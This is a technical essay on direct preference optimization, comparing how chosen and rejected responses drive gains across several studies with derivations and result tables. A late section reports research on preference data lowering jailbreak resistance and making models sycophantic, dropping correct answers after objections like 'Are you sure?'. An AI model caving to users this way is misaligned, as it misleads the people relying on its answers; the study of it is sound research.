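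The differences of 0.8 and 1.4 points are also small compared with the likely error. With 805 questions, the standard error of a single win rate can be about 1.6 points, and retraining does not remove this error because the questions stay the same. Comparing models on the same questions reduces it, but Pan and colleagues don't report how much their three runs varied.

### Mixing in the model's own responses

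Pan and colleagues also replaced a tenth or a fifth of the pairs with pairs that included the starting model's own responses. The model wrote eight responses to each selected prompt, and the reward model picked the best. With best-tier chosen responses, replacing a tenth of the pairs raised the win rate from 34.5 to 39.4, and replacing a fifth raised it to 39.2. With low-quality chosen responses, the same replacements raised it from 25.8 to 27.7 and 27.4, respectively. They conclude that on-policy data strengthens a good dataset but cannot make up for poor chosen responses.

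The paper describes its procedure in two ways, so it is unclear which side of the pairs caused the improvement. In its algorithm, a new response that outscores the chosen one replaces it, and the old chosen response becomes the rejected one. Otherwise, the new response becomes the rejected one. The chosen responses could therefore have improved. But the main text describes the new responses as rejected ones, and according to the appendix, the mixed datasets kept the same chosen responses.

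If the chosen responses did stay the same, changing a tenth of the rejected ones added 4.9 points, more than the 2.9 points separating the four rejected tiers. The source of a rejected response would then matter more than its reward score. (The low-quality baseline is also mislabelled: its listed mean reward is that of the medium tier, but its scores match the low/worst run.)

### When DPO reduces to SFT

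The paper's most direct evidence about suppression comes from comparing DPO with SFT. Its theory covers a version of online DPO in which the chosen responses are fixed and each rejected response is a fresh sample from the model in training. For such samples, the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \ell_\theta(y)\big] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = 0$$

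The last step holds because the probabilities always sum to one. In the four-answer example, suppressing each answer as often as the model gives it raises and lowers each logit by equal amounts on average.

DPO's weight is not constant, but for small margins it is close to $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{m}{4}$. The constant half multiplies a suppression term that averages to zero. The part that depends on the margin leaves a mild pull towards the reference model:

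$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

This is SFT on the chosen responses with a small penalty for drifting. The approximation is close at a margin of 1, where it gives a weight of 0.25 and the true weight is 0.27. At a margin of 2, it gives zero, although the true weight is 0.12.

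The result also requires the rejected response to be an ordinary sample. If a developer draws several responses and rejects the worst, or rejects only answers that a program marks as wrong, the suppression term no longer averages to zero. The same happens with a fixed dataset once the model has moved away from the distribution that produced the data. The theorem therefore does not apply to most DPO training or to negative-only reinforcement learning.

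Pan and colleagues tested the prediction on the best tier. These are the UltraFeedback results, with their best/worst run added for comparison:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| SFT on best responses | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| Online DPO | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
| DPO, fixed best/worst pairs | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |

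SFT and online DPO scored within two points of each other on every test, as the theory predicts. On AlpacaEval, SFT alone achieved 97% of the gain from fixed best/worst pairs. This is good evidence that reinforcement was enough for that score, and much more informative than the flat scores across rejected tiers.

The other columns show a different pattern. DPO on fixed pairs beat SFT by 5.1 points on TruthfulQA, 3.3 on IFEval and 3.2 on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. On IFEval and MMLU, SFT left the model slightly below its starting score. On Open Assistant 2, SFT raised the AlpacaEval score to 18.7, achieving 73% of the gain from best/worst pairs. The SFT runs also used twice the peak learning rate of the DPO runs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing the suppression term.

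The most useful missing run is SFT on the low tier. If it scored about 25, reinforcement would explain nearly all of the 13 points that the low/worst pairs gained. If it scored 15, suppression or its interaction with reinforcement would account for about 11 of them. Rejected responses may add a lot when the chosen responses are mediocre, even if they add little when the chosen responses are excellent.

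### Why a flat series does not show that suppression is weak

Every DPO run in the tier experiment used rejected responses. The similar scores across four tiers of rejected responses show that the tiers were about equally useful, but not how much suppression contributed. The scores would be just as similar if suppression added ten points to every run as if it added nothing.

Keeping the chosen responses fixed doesn't keep reinforcement fixed either, because DPO scales the reinforcing and suppressing terms by the same weight. In *Instruction Quality Matters*, Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) point out that this weight soon becomes small when the rejected response is trivially bad, so worse rejected responses can also shorten the period in which training reinforces the chosen ones.

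Pan and colleagues' formula for the ideal result of DPO gives no special role to the chosen side. Let $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$ be the distributions of chosen and rejected responses. If the dataset draws them independently for each prompt and the model can represent any distribution, the loss is lowest at

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_c(y\mid x)}{\pi_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

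Doubling a response's frequency among the chosen responses has the same effect as halving it among the rejected ones. Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of rejected responses often matters little because two rejected distributions may differ only where chosen responses are rare, and the ratio of chosen to rejected frequency is small there in both cases. They are right, but elsewhere the formula is extremely sensitive to the rejected distribution because setting $\beta = 0.1$ raises the ratio to the tenth power.

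Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, which the reference model gives equally often, and A makes up 60% of the chosen responses. If A also makes up 50% of the rejected responses, the ideal model gives A 98% of the time. If A makes up 65% of the rejected responses, the ideal model gives A only 11% of the time. The preferred answer changes even though the chosen responses are the same. Real training stops long before this optimum, so the example shows only that the formula cannot justify ignoring the rejected responses.

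### Do absent answers stay the same?

The paper also proves that a DPO step doesn't change the probabilities of good responses that appear in no pair, so the model can learn high-quality responses only if the dataset contains them. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove nearly the same result in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. If this result held for real models, it would severely limit what suppression could achieve, because the probability taken from rejected responses could never move to a good answer outside the data.

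Both proofs treat each response's log-ratio as a number that training can change independently. Even under that assumption, the statement is true only before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. In the four-answer example, the joint update left A's logit unchanged, but A's probability fell from 0.500 to 0.337.

In a language model, the responses also share parameters. If $g_y$ is the gradient of an absent response's log-probability, one small DPO step with learning rate $\eta$ changes that log-probability by about

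$$\Delta \ell(y) \approx \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(g_y\cdot g_c - g_y\cdot g_r\big)$$

This is zero only if the absent response's gradient has the same dot product with the chosen and rejected gradients. The proofs leave out these dot products between the gradients of different responses.

For each of 64 prompts, Kim and colleagues prepared a chosen response, a rejected one, an unrelated one, and a lightly edited version of the chosen one. After one training step on a single chosen-rejected pair, the probability of the unrelated response had hardly changed, but the edited version had become noticeably more likely, although it was not in the data. When they took one step on all the pairs together, many chosen responses became less likely, which they attribute to interference between similar responses. The theorem is a fair approximation for unrelated text but a poor one for paraphrases,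 where a model would be expected to generalise.

Under the same simplification, the two papers also prove that whether DPO makes a response in the data more or less likely depends on the responses it is compared with. Its probability rises if it wins more often than the model's implicit rewards predict, and falls if it wins less often. For example, if the predicted win rate is 80%, DPO makes the response more likely when it actually wins 95% of its comparisons, and less likely when it faces stronger opponents and wins only 70%.

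### The same chosen responses with different rejected ones

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) varied the rejected responses over a wider range. They sampled 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt from the model they were about to train and scored them with a reward model. They kept seven: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to the mean reward $\mu$ and to one and two standard deviations $\sigma$ above and below it. These form 21 possible pairs. They trained four models on each kind of pair, for a total of 84 trained models.

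The table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates for runs that always used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one. The models marked SFT had only supervised fine-tuning before DPO.

| Rejected response | Llama-3-8B SFT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B SFT | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.50 | 23.75 | 6.90 | 17.63 |
| $\mu + 2\sigma$ | 10.58 | 25.94 | 7.98 | 19.77 |
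| $\mu + \sigma$ | 17.58 | 38.14 | 16.08 | 23.28 |
| $\mu$ | 17.78 | 47.69 | 17.32 | 28.90 |
| $\mu - \sigma$ | 18.58 | 47.79 | 17.33 | 31.69 |
| $\mu - 2\sigma$ | 19.07 | 48.12 | 19.59 | 34.23 |
| Lowest | 16.82 | 43.11 | 15.86 | 33.49 |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained from 2.2 to 24.4 points depending on the rejected response, with identical chosen responses. Its score also rose from 29.6 to 48.1 as the quality of the chosen response increased, with the rejected response fixed at $\mu - 2\sigma$.

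These results are compatible with those of Pan and colleagues. Between $\mu$ and $\mu - 2\sigma$, the scores of three of the four models changed by little more than two points. Pan and colleagues' tiers probably fell mostly in a similar range, where scores change little. They accept that DPO can learn little from two responses that are nearly alike, but their experiment did not include such a pair.

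For all four models, rejecting the lowest-reward response gave worse results than rejecting the one at $\mu - 2\sigma$. This affects the common recipe of pairing the highest and lowest of $n$ samples. When Xiao and colleagues used that recipe, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 45.2 with $n = 5$ but 42.0 with $n = 400$, although the chosen responses were better with 400 samples. Keeping those chosen responses but rejecting the response at $\mu - 2\sigma$ raised the score to 49.1. They recommend pairing the highest of many samples with the lowest of five. The lowest of five is a substitute for the response at $\mu - 2\sigma$, although for normally distributed rewards it would on average be only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean.

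Even a 22-point difference from changing only the rejected responses doesn't prove that suppression produced the gain. With near-ties, the training loss barely fell, so DPO's weight stayed high and the chosen responses kept receiving reinforcement. The similar rejected responses may have cancelled that reinforcement. SFT on the highest-scoring responses would help distinguish the explanations. A score near 48 would suggest that reinforcement alone can produce the gain and that suppression in the near-ties blocked it, while a score near 26 would suggest that the gain depended on the contrast between chosen and rejected responses.

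*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* changes only the source of the rejected responses, on programming tasks. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on correct solutions from GPT-4o, then applied DPO with further correct GPT-4o solutions as the chosen responses. Every rejected response failed at least one test. The 14-billion-parameter model reached a success rate of 59.73% when the rejected responses came from its own original version, and 63.28% when they came from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters.

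As a control, the researchers replaced the rejected response with gibberish of the same length, which added little beyond continued training on the chosen solutions. Wrong solutions taken from other prompts did better than gibberish at every model size, even with their code tokens shuffled. Part of the benefit therefore came from contrast with recognisably code-like text rather than from correcting a particular mistake.

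Rejected responses that were less likely under the model gave better results than more likely ones for every source the researchers tried. With candidates from one 1.5-billion-parameter source, the less likely responses gave 63.14%, compared with 61.88% for the more likely ones. These results also count against the idea that suppression helps mainly by removing a model's most frequent errors.

### What the tiers measure

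Pan and colleagues ranked all their responses with one reward model, partly because they needed a common scale for responses from different sources. On 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, its rankings disagreed with those of a language model judge, and training on the reward model's selections gave better results. This supports using the reward model to select data, but it does not show that a one-point difference reflects the same gap in quality among bad responses as among good ones. If the scores separate bad responses less reliably, the low and worst tiers may be closer in quality than they appear, which would make the rejected side look less important.

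*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that 20–30% of pairs in popular preference datasets violate "reward coherence", which suggests that labels and reward scores often conflict. Building tiers from the scores removes the visible conflict but not the errors in the scores. In the table of six datasets, two had the same rejected responses, and raising the chosen responses' mean reward by only 0.58 added 3.2 points of win rate. That is about twice the effect per reward point in the tier series, so mean reward doesn't capture everything that affected win rate.

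Higher-scoring chosen responses don't always produce large gains either. Kim and colleagues also trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on UltraFeedback after replacing each chosen response that scored lower than one of 16 samples from the model. The new model beat one trained on the original pairs in 52.7% of comparisons, even though the same reward model was used to select the data and score the comparisons. A second round raised the win rate to 58.6% but lowered the IFEval score from 76.2 to 68.6.

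The prompts also need to stay the same. Lee and colleagues sorted 1,500 UltraFeedback prompts by clarity and similar criteria, sampled responses from a Llama-3-8B model, and found that better prompts raised the scores of both the best and the worst samples. In a separate experiment, they rewrote weak prompts and generated new pairs, which raised the model's AlpacaEval win rate after DPO from 11.9% to 18.8%. If a developer filters each dataset separately, dropping prompts that lack a response in some quality tier, the datasets can end up with different prompts, and the effect of that difference can look like an effect of response quality.

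### Checklist for a one-sided data experiment

1. **Prompts and training.** Use only prompts that have a response in every tier, and keep the starting checkpoint, number of updates, $\beta$ and learning rate the same in all DPO runs.
2. **Combinations.** Train on every chosen tier paired with every lower tier. Varying one side at a time from a single corner, as Pan and colleagues did, can't show whether the effect of the rejected tier depends on the chosen one.
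3. **Range.** Include near-ties and extreme rejected responses, since the flat region lies between them.
4. **Runs without rejected responses.** Run SFT on each chosen tier, not only the best, and tune its learning rate separately.
5. **Uninformative rejected responses.** Include gibberish of matching length and rejected responses from other prompts, to find out whether their content matters.
6. **Source.** Record which model wrote each response and how likely the starting model finds it. Where possible, vary quality within one source, then vary the source at similar quality.
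7. **Quality scores.** Score a sample of responses again with a second reward model or human raters, and report the gap for individual prompts as well as the average.
8. **Training record.** Log the weight and both log-probabilities for each pair, to check whether the unchanged chosen responses received similar reinforcement in every run.
9. **Evaluation.** Use tests with verifiable answers alongside a judge model, and report the variation between repeated runs.
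10. **Wording of the claim.** State which responses replaced which, and by how much the score changed. Attribute the change to reinforcement or suppression only if runs without one of the signals support it.

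## Pairs whose chosen answers are no better than the model's own

A model can improve after DPO simply by imitating chosen responses that are better than its own. A developer can rule this out by using chosen responses that the model gains nothing from imitating. SFT on these responses alone should leave the model's score unchanged or lower it. If DPO on the full pairs raises the score, the gain needed the contrast with the rejected responses.

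Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, built a theory and a training recipe around this test. The "delta" is the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected responses in a pair. They hypothesize that training on some natural preference pairs can make a model's responses better than the chosen ones, even when SFT on the chosen responses would hurt the model or do nothing.

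### Weak responses that help only in pairs

Geng and colleagues began with UltraFeedback and removed every response from a model rated above 1100 on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. The highest-rated remaining model, Vicuna-33B, was rated 1091. They then trained two stronger models, rated 1103 and 1176, on the remaining responses. Each model's score is its average over eight benchmarks.

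| Training | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| SFT on chosen responses | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| DPO on the pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 |

SFT lowered the 8B model's scores most on IFEval, from 78.2 to 59.9, and on AlpacaEval 2, from 24.9 to 8.9. DPO raised both scores slightly.

This experiment has two weaknesses. A leaderboard rating measures a model's average performance, and each chosen response was the highest-scoring one available, so some may have been better than what Llama would have written. The lowest learning rate tried for SFT was higher than the highest tried for DPO, so the runs differ in learning rate as well as in whether they used rejected responses.

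A second experiment largely avoids both problems. The chosen responses were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own answers to 50,000 prompts, generated with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. The rejected responses came from the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The learning rates tried for SFT and DPO overlapped. SFT on the model's own answers lowered the model's average benchmark score from 63.9 to 62.7, while DPO raised it to 64.3, with gains on seven of the eight benchmarks. When Geng and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected labels, DPO lowered the average to 63.2. The 0.4-point gain is small and the results have no error bars, so the agreement between the two experiments is more convincing than either one alone.

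The second experiment comes close to isolating suppression, but its chosen responses were greedy answers. Reinforcing these makes the model's most likely answers even more likely, which may be why SFT lowered the score. Repeating the experiment with ordinary samples from the model would give clearer evidence about suppression. The gradients of such samples average to zero, so the first update would on average only suppress the smaller model's answers. Later in training, reinforcement would mainly pull the model back towards its starting point.

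### Counting bold sections

Geng and colleagues used the number of bold section headings in a response as a stand-in for quality, because they could control it exactly. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write responses with a set number of sections and trained the same model on 16,384 examples. Before training, the model produced 5.9 sections on average when a prompt asked for bold sections.

| Method | Sections in chosen | Sections in rejected | Sections generated after training |
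|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

The model learned to write more sections from pairs in which both responses had fewer than it already wrote. The pairs with equal numbers of sections show that DPO on this kind of text doesn't add sections by itself. Reversing the labels, with the same texts and method, reversed the result, so the direction of the preference caused the change. But the reversed run swaps both signals at once, reinforcing the two-section responses and suppressing the three-section ones, so it can't show whether reinforcement or suppression mattered more.

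The result also shows that training on a contrast can push a model far beyond its examples. The responses in each pair differed by one section, which indicates which way to change but not how much, and the trained model put almost every word in bold. SFT on nine-section responses also overshot its examples, so overshooting is not unique to preference pairs.

### The missing suppression-only run

Three of the four scores needed to attribute the gain in sections are available: 5.9 without training, about 4.4 with reinforcement alone (approximated by SFT) and 81.1 with both signals. Geng and colleagues did not train with suppression alone, and the Shapley split depends heavily on what that run would have produced:

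| Sections after suppression alone (hypothetical) | Reinforcement's share of the gain | Suppression's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0, because the text falls apart | 39.8 | 35.4 |
| 5.9, no change | 36.9 | 38.4 |
| 82.6, no interaction | -1.5 | 76.7 |

The published results fit all three rows. They show that the gain depends on the contrast between the two responses, but not that suppressing the rejected response would be enough to produce it.

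Reinforcing the chosen response could be essential even when that response is no better than the model's own. Suppressing the rejected response also makes the grammar, topic and wording that the two responses share less likely, and reinforcement cancels much of that effect. The gain would then come from the interaction between reinforcement and suppression, and a developer who removed reinforcement because SFT on the chosen responses had failed could lose all of it.

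### Matching a dataset built with stronger models

Geng and colleagues next tested the idea on a full post-training recipe. The developers of Tülu 3 had built its preference data by collecting responses from many models, some with over 70 billion parameters, and paying about $10,000 to have GPT-4o score them. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT. For each dataset, they took every chosen response from one small model and every rejected response from a smaller model in the same family. The results are average scores over eleven benchmarks.

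| Preference data | Chosen model's own average | Tülu's average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | Many models | 63.0 |

Training on the best small-model pairs matched training on the original data, although GPT-4o rated their chosen responses lower, at an average of 3.98 out of 5 compared with 4.44. The final scores differed by 0.4 points, which is best treated as a tie because Geng and colleagues reported the best of several random seeds for their top run. When GPT-4o relabelled the small-model pairs, it agreed in 80.5% of cases with the assumption that the larger model's response was better, and training on its labels gave a score of 62.9.

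Despite the averages, imitation could still have helped on some tests. Qwen 2.5 3B beats Tülu on the three tests with the largest gains, which are MATH (63.1 to 31.2), AlpacaEval and TruthfulQA. Imitation is a less likely explanation on IFEval, where Qwen scores only 64.0 but DPO raised Tülu from 71.3 to 78.6.

The cleanest pair overall takes its chosen responses from Qwen 2.5 1.5B and its rejected ones from Qwen 2.5 0.5B. The 1.5B model is better than Tülu only on MATH, but after training on this pair, Tülu's scores on the other ten benchmarks still rose by about 1.4 points on average.

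### When a larger gap stops helping

To see how the size of the gap affects performance, Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on each of the 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored 10,000 responses from each Qwen model on the five-point scale. The trained models' averages rose with the gap until it reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fit the same curve. Those data and the Qwen 3B pairs both have gaps above that level, which helps explain why they performed equally well.

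Training on two of the 21 datasets made the model worse. Both datasets paired chosen responses from the 72B model with rejected responses from either the 32B or the 14B model. Chosen and rejected responses both became less likely during training, a case of likelihood displacement. Geng and colleagues suspect that this drop is most harmful when both responses are far better than the model's own, because suppressing them then removes good behaviour.

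The model's size does not always predict whether a pair will help. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) found that data from single pairs of generators lowered OLMo2-1B-SFT's average by 0.14 points, while judged responses from many models raised it by 4.80.

### Why two poor teachers can give a useful signal

Geng and colleagues proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier. A student and two teachers each have a vector $\theta$ and label a point $x$ as 1 if the dot product $\langle\theta, x\rangle$ is positive and 0 if it is negative. A vector $\theta^*$ gives the correct labels. The points come from a standard normal distribution in $d$ dimensions, so a model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its vector and $\theta^*$. Let $\alpha$ be the cosine of that angle, written $\alpha_0$ for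 the student, $\alpha_c$ for the better teacher and $\alpha_r$ for the worse one, so $\alpha_c > \alpha_r$.

Training raises the log-probability of the better teacher's label $y_c$ and lowers that of the worse teacher's label $y_r$, without DPO's pair weight. The gradient of $\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is $(y - \sigma(\langle\theta,x\rangle))\,x$. Subtracting one gradient from the other cancels the student's own prediction:

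$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_c\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_r\mid x) = (y_c - y_r)\,x$$

Points on which the teachers agree therefore contribute nothing. Averaged over all points, the update moves the student in the direction

$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

The part of $v$ that points along $\theta^*$ has size $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$. It is positive whenever one teacher is better than the other, however poor both are. The rest of $v$ is the difference between the teachers' errors. If $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ are the parts of the three unit-length vectors perpendicular to $\theta^*$, training improves the student at first when

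$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;-\; \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\ e_c - e_r\rangle \;>\; 0$$

The second term is a problem only if the teachers' errors reinforce the student's. In many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost perpendicular, so this term is usually close to zero. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of random teacher pairs would improve the student when there are more than 2,000 dimensions. Training also has to stop early, because training for too long would turn the student towards the direction $v$, which is only 57% accurate in this example if the errors are unrelated.

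The theorem does not say which signal does the work, and a small calculation shows that either can. Take a student that is 79.5% accurate and teachers that are 70.5% and 59.0% accurate. Reinforcement adds a tenth of the better teacher's vector to the student's, and suppression subtracts a tenth of the worse teacher's. (The calculation leaves out a term that changes only the length of the student's vector.)

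| Update | Accuracy if all three share the same error | Accuracy if their errors are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| Reinforcement alone | 78.7% | 80.5% |
| Suppression alone | 81.6% | 78.8% |
| Both | 80.5% | 79.8% |

Using both signals helps in either case. When the models share an error, imitating either teacher would make the student worse, but the difference between the teachers is useful because much of the shared error cancels, and the whole gain comes from suppression. When the errors are unrelated, the whole gain comes from reinforcement, and imitating only the better teacher would work better at this step size.

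Most teacher pairs covered by the theorem are of the second kind, but the experiments in which SFT lowered the score look more like the first. However, long SFT would also lower accuracy when the errors are unrelated, because the student would approach its teacher's 70.5% accuracy.

### SFT and DPO in Olmo 3

The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained with delta learning. The report compares SFT and DPO on a 7-billion-parameter development model. Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones, both with reasoning included. The report averages scores over ten benchmarks, including AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench (programming) and IFEval.

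| Model | Average | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, source of chosen responses | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, source of rejected responses | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 |
| Starting model | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| SFT on chosen responses | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

SFT lowered scores on every benchmark, while DPO raised the average by 2.6 points, mostly through gains in mathematics, coding and reasoning. The IFEval score fell more under DPO than under SFT.

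The chosen responses here came from a model almost 13 points better than the one in training, so they were not weak in the sense that Geng and colleagues required. They failed only as examples to imitate. The developers conjecture that these responses were worse than the examples the model had already seen in SFT. This is plausible because the developers had checked code and instruction-following responses in the earlier SFT data for correctness, but filtered the chosen responses only by topic and for mentions of other models' identities. A strong model's unchecked answers can include mistakes that such a check would have removed.

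DPO also raised pass@k on AIME problems, which suggests that suppression contributed, but the comparison has neither a reversed-label run nor a suppression-only run.

### The same contrast made a model more sycophantic

Preference pairs can also transfer differences that nobody intended. Geng and colleagues noticed this with jailbreaks, prompts that try to get around a model's safety training. Tülu's average resistance to jailbreaks fell from 90.1 to 74.7 after training on pairs that favored Qwen 2.5 3B's responses over Qwen 2.5 1.5B's. The 3B model is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model, so training on its responses may have passed on that weakness. That can't be the whole explanation, because resistance also fell to 82.0 with the Llama pairs, where the chosen responses came from the more resistant model.

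Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied sycophantic agreement, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. They used eleven objections, such as "Are you sure?", and 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer. The sycophancy rate is the share of correct answers that the model changes to wrong ones.

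They started from the SFT checkpoint of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. The model's DPO data consist mainly of two equal parts. The first pairs chosen responses from Qwen3-32B with rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B, and the second contains pairs that GPT-4.1 selected from a pool of models. For DPO on the Qwen pairs alone, the paper reports a rate of 35% in its text and 38.1% in its full results table. The figures below come from the table.

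| Training | Data | Sycophancy rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12.5 |
| SFT on chosen responses | Full | 21.3 |
| DPO | Full | 31.6 |
| DPO | Qwen pairs only | 38.1 |
| DPO, labels reversed | Qwen pairs only | 0.6 |
| APO-Zero | Full | 32.4 |
| KTO | Full | 33.6 |
| SimPO | Full | 39.2 |
| IPO | Full | 42.4 |
| ORPO | Full | 44.1 |
| APO-Down | Full | 44.5 |

APO-Zero and APO-Down also train on preference pairs. All six alternatives raised the rate at least as much as DPO did. The APO-Down figure is unreliable because about half of that model's replies to the objections contained no readable answer. For IPO, the share was 27%.

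SFT on the chosen responses gained 8.8 points on the full data, 46% of DPO's 19.1-point rise. Imitating those responses may therefore explain part of DPO's effect, and the contrast between chosen and rejected responses accounts for the rest. This split is approximate because SFT used five times DPO's learning rate.

The reversed-label result is not decisive either, because Qwen3-0.6B, whose responses became the chosen ones, has a sycophancy rate of 0.6%, and imitating it could produce the same figure. The reversed run also lowered the trained model's MMLU accuracy from 56.3% to 39.3%.

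Stronger evidence against imitation comes from the other generators that Blank and colleagues tried with the same prompts:

| Chosen over rejected | Chosen model's own rate (%) | Rejected model's own rate (%) | Rate after DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B | 13.6 | 0.6 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3-4B over Qwen3-0.6B | 6.7 | 0.6 | 28.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B over OLMo-2-32B | 46.4 | 27.1 | 17.9 |
| OLMo-2-32B over OLMo-2-7B | 27.1 | 46.4 | 11.9 |

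Preferring Qwen3-4B's responses more than doubled the trained model's sycophancy rate, even though Qwen3-4B is less sycophantic than the starting model. Preferring responses from OLMo-2-7B, which is far more sycophantic, had a much smaller effect because the rejected model was sycophantic too. Across 15 pairs of generators, the logarithm of the ratio between the chosen and rejected models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate.

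Blank and colleagues found no dialogues in the training data that showed this kind of sycophancy. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and just 11 involved a factual correction by the user. Chosen responses did not endorse users' views more often than rejected ones. Removing the 60,000 examples that one data-attribution method linked most closely to the behaviour did not reduce it, so many examples across the dataset seem to contribute a little each.

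Whether DPO increases sycophancy depends on the preference data. Tülu-3-8B-SFT had a sycophancy rate of 11.4%, which fell to 7.0% after DPO on its original preference pairs. When DPO used the same prompts but with Qwen3-32B responses chosen over Qwen3-0.6B ones, the rate rose to 27.0% instead.

The effect also depends on how the user objects. When the user named a specific wrong option, the Olmo starting model already gave in 97.5% of the time, and DPO barely changed that. DPO mainly increased how often the model dropped a correct answer after a vague objection.

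### When the quality of chosen responses matters

These results seem to conflict with Pan and colleagues' finding that the quality of chosen responses dominates. Comparing the chosen responses with what each starting model could already do resolves much of the conflict. The changes below are in points and, except in the last row, are averaged over each study's benchmarks.

| Experiment | Chosen responses relative to the starting model | Change after SFT | Change after DPO |
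|---|---|---|---|
| Geng: older chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mostly weaker | -7.8 | +0.6 |
| Geng: own answers, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Equal | -1.2 | +0.4 |
| Olmo 3: Qwen3-32B responses | From a stronger model, but not useful to imitate | -5.8 | +2.6 |
| Pan: best responses, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, AlpacaEval 2 only | Much better | +23.1 | +23.8 |

Reinforcement alone produced almost the whole gain when the chosen responses were much better than the model's own, and improving them further gave the model more to imitate. When imitation no longer helped, any gain had to come from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses. A developer can tell which case applies by testing whether SFT on the chosen responses improves the model. The Olmo 3 comparison shows that the generator's benchmark score is not enough to determine this.

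Geng and Pan both used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, yet their results still disagree. Geng and colleagues found that improving the chosen responses added little once they came from a model as good as Tülu, whereas Pan and colleagues found that scores kept rising steeply. This is partly because they used different tests. Pan's rise was mainly on AlpacaEval, and a ten-point gain on that test raises an average of eleven benchmarks by less than one point.

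But Geng's AlpacaEval results also count against the view that high-quality chosen responses are necessary. Training Tülu to prefer Qwen 2.5 3B's responses over the 1.5B model's raised its score from 12.2 to 36.1, close to the 36.5 that Pan and colleagues reached with their best and worst responses. Qwen 2.5 3B itself scores only 17.8. Geng and colleagues had several times as many prompts available, which may have made up for the weaker responses.

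## Ruling out length, style, training settings and judge bias

A gain that requires both the chosen and rejected responses may not reflect better answers. The contrast between them can teach a model to write longer answers or format them differently, and a judge may reward either change. An unsuitable learning rate can also make a useful training signal look worthless. A developer who overlooks these causes may credit reinforcement or suppression with improving the answers when neither did.

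### Length

Standard DPO sums log-ratios over tokens, so a longer response has more influence on the margin. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token in a 300-token chosen response by 0.02 and lowers that of every token in a 100-token rejected response by 0.02. The chosen response adds 6 to the plain margin and the rejected response adds 2. The chosen side seems to account for 75% of the change, although training moved each token by the same amount. If the lengths were reversed, the rejected side would seem to account for 75%.

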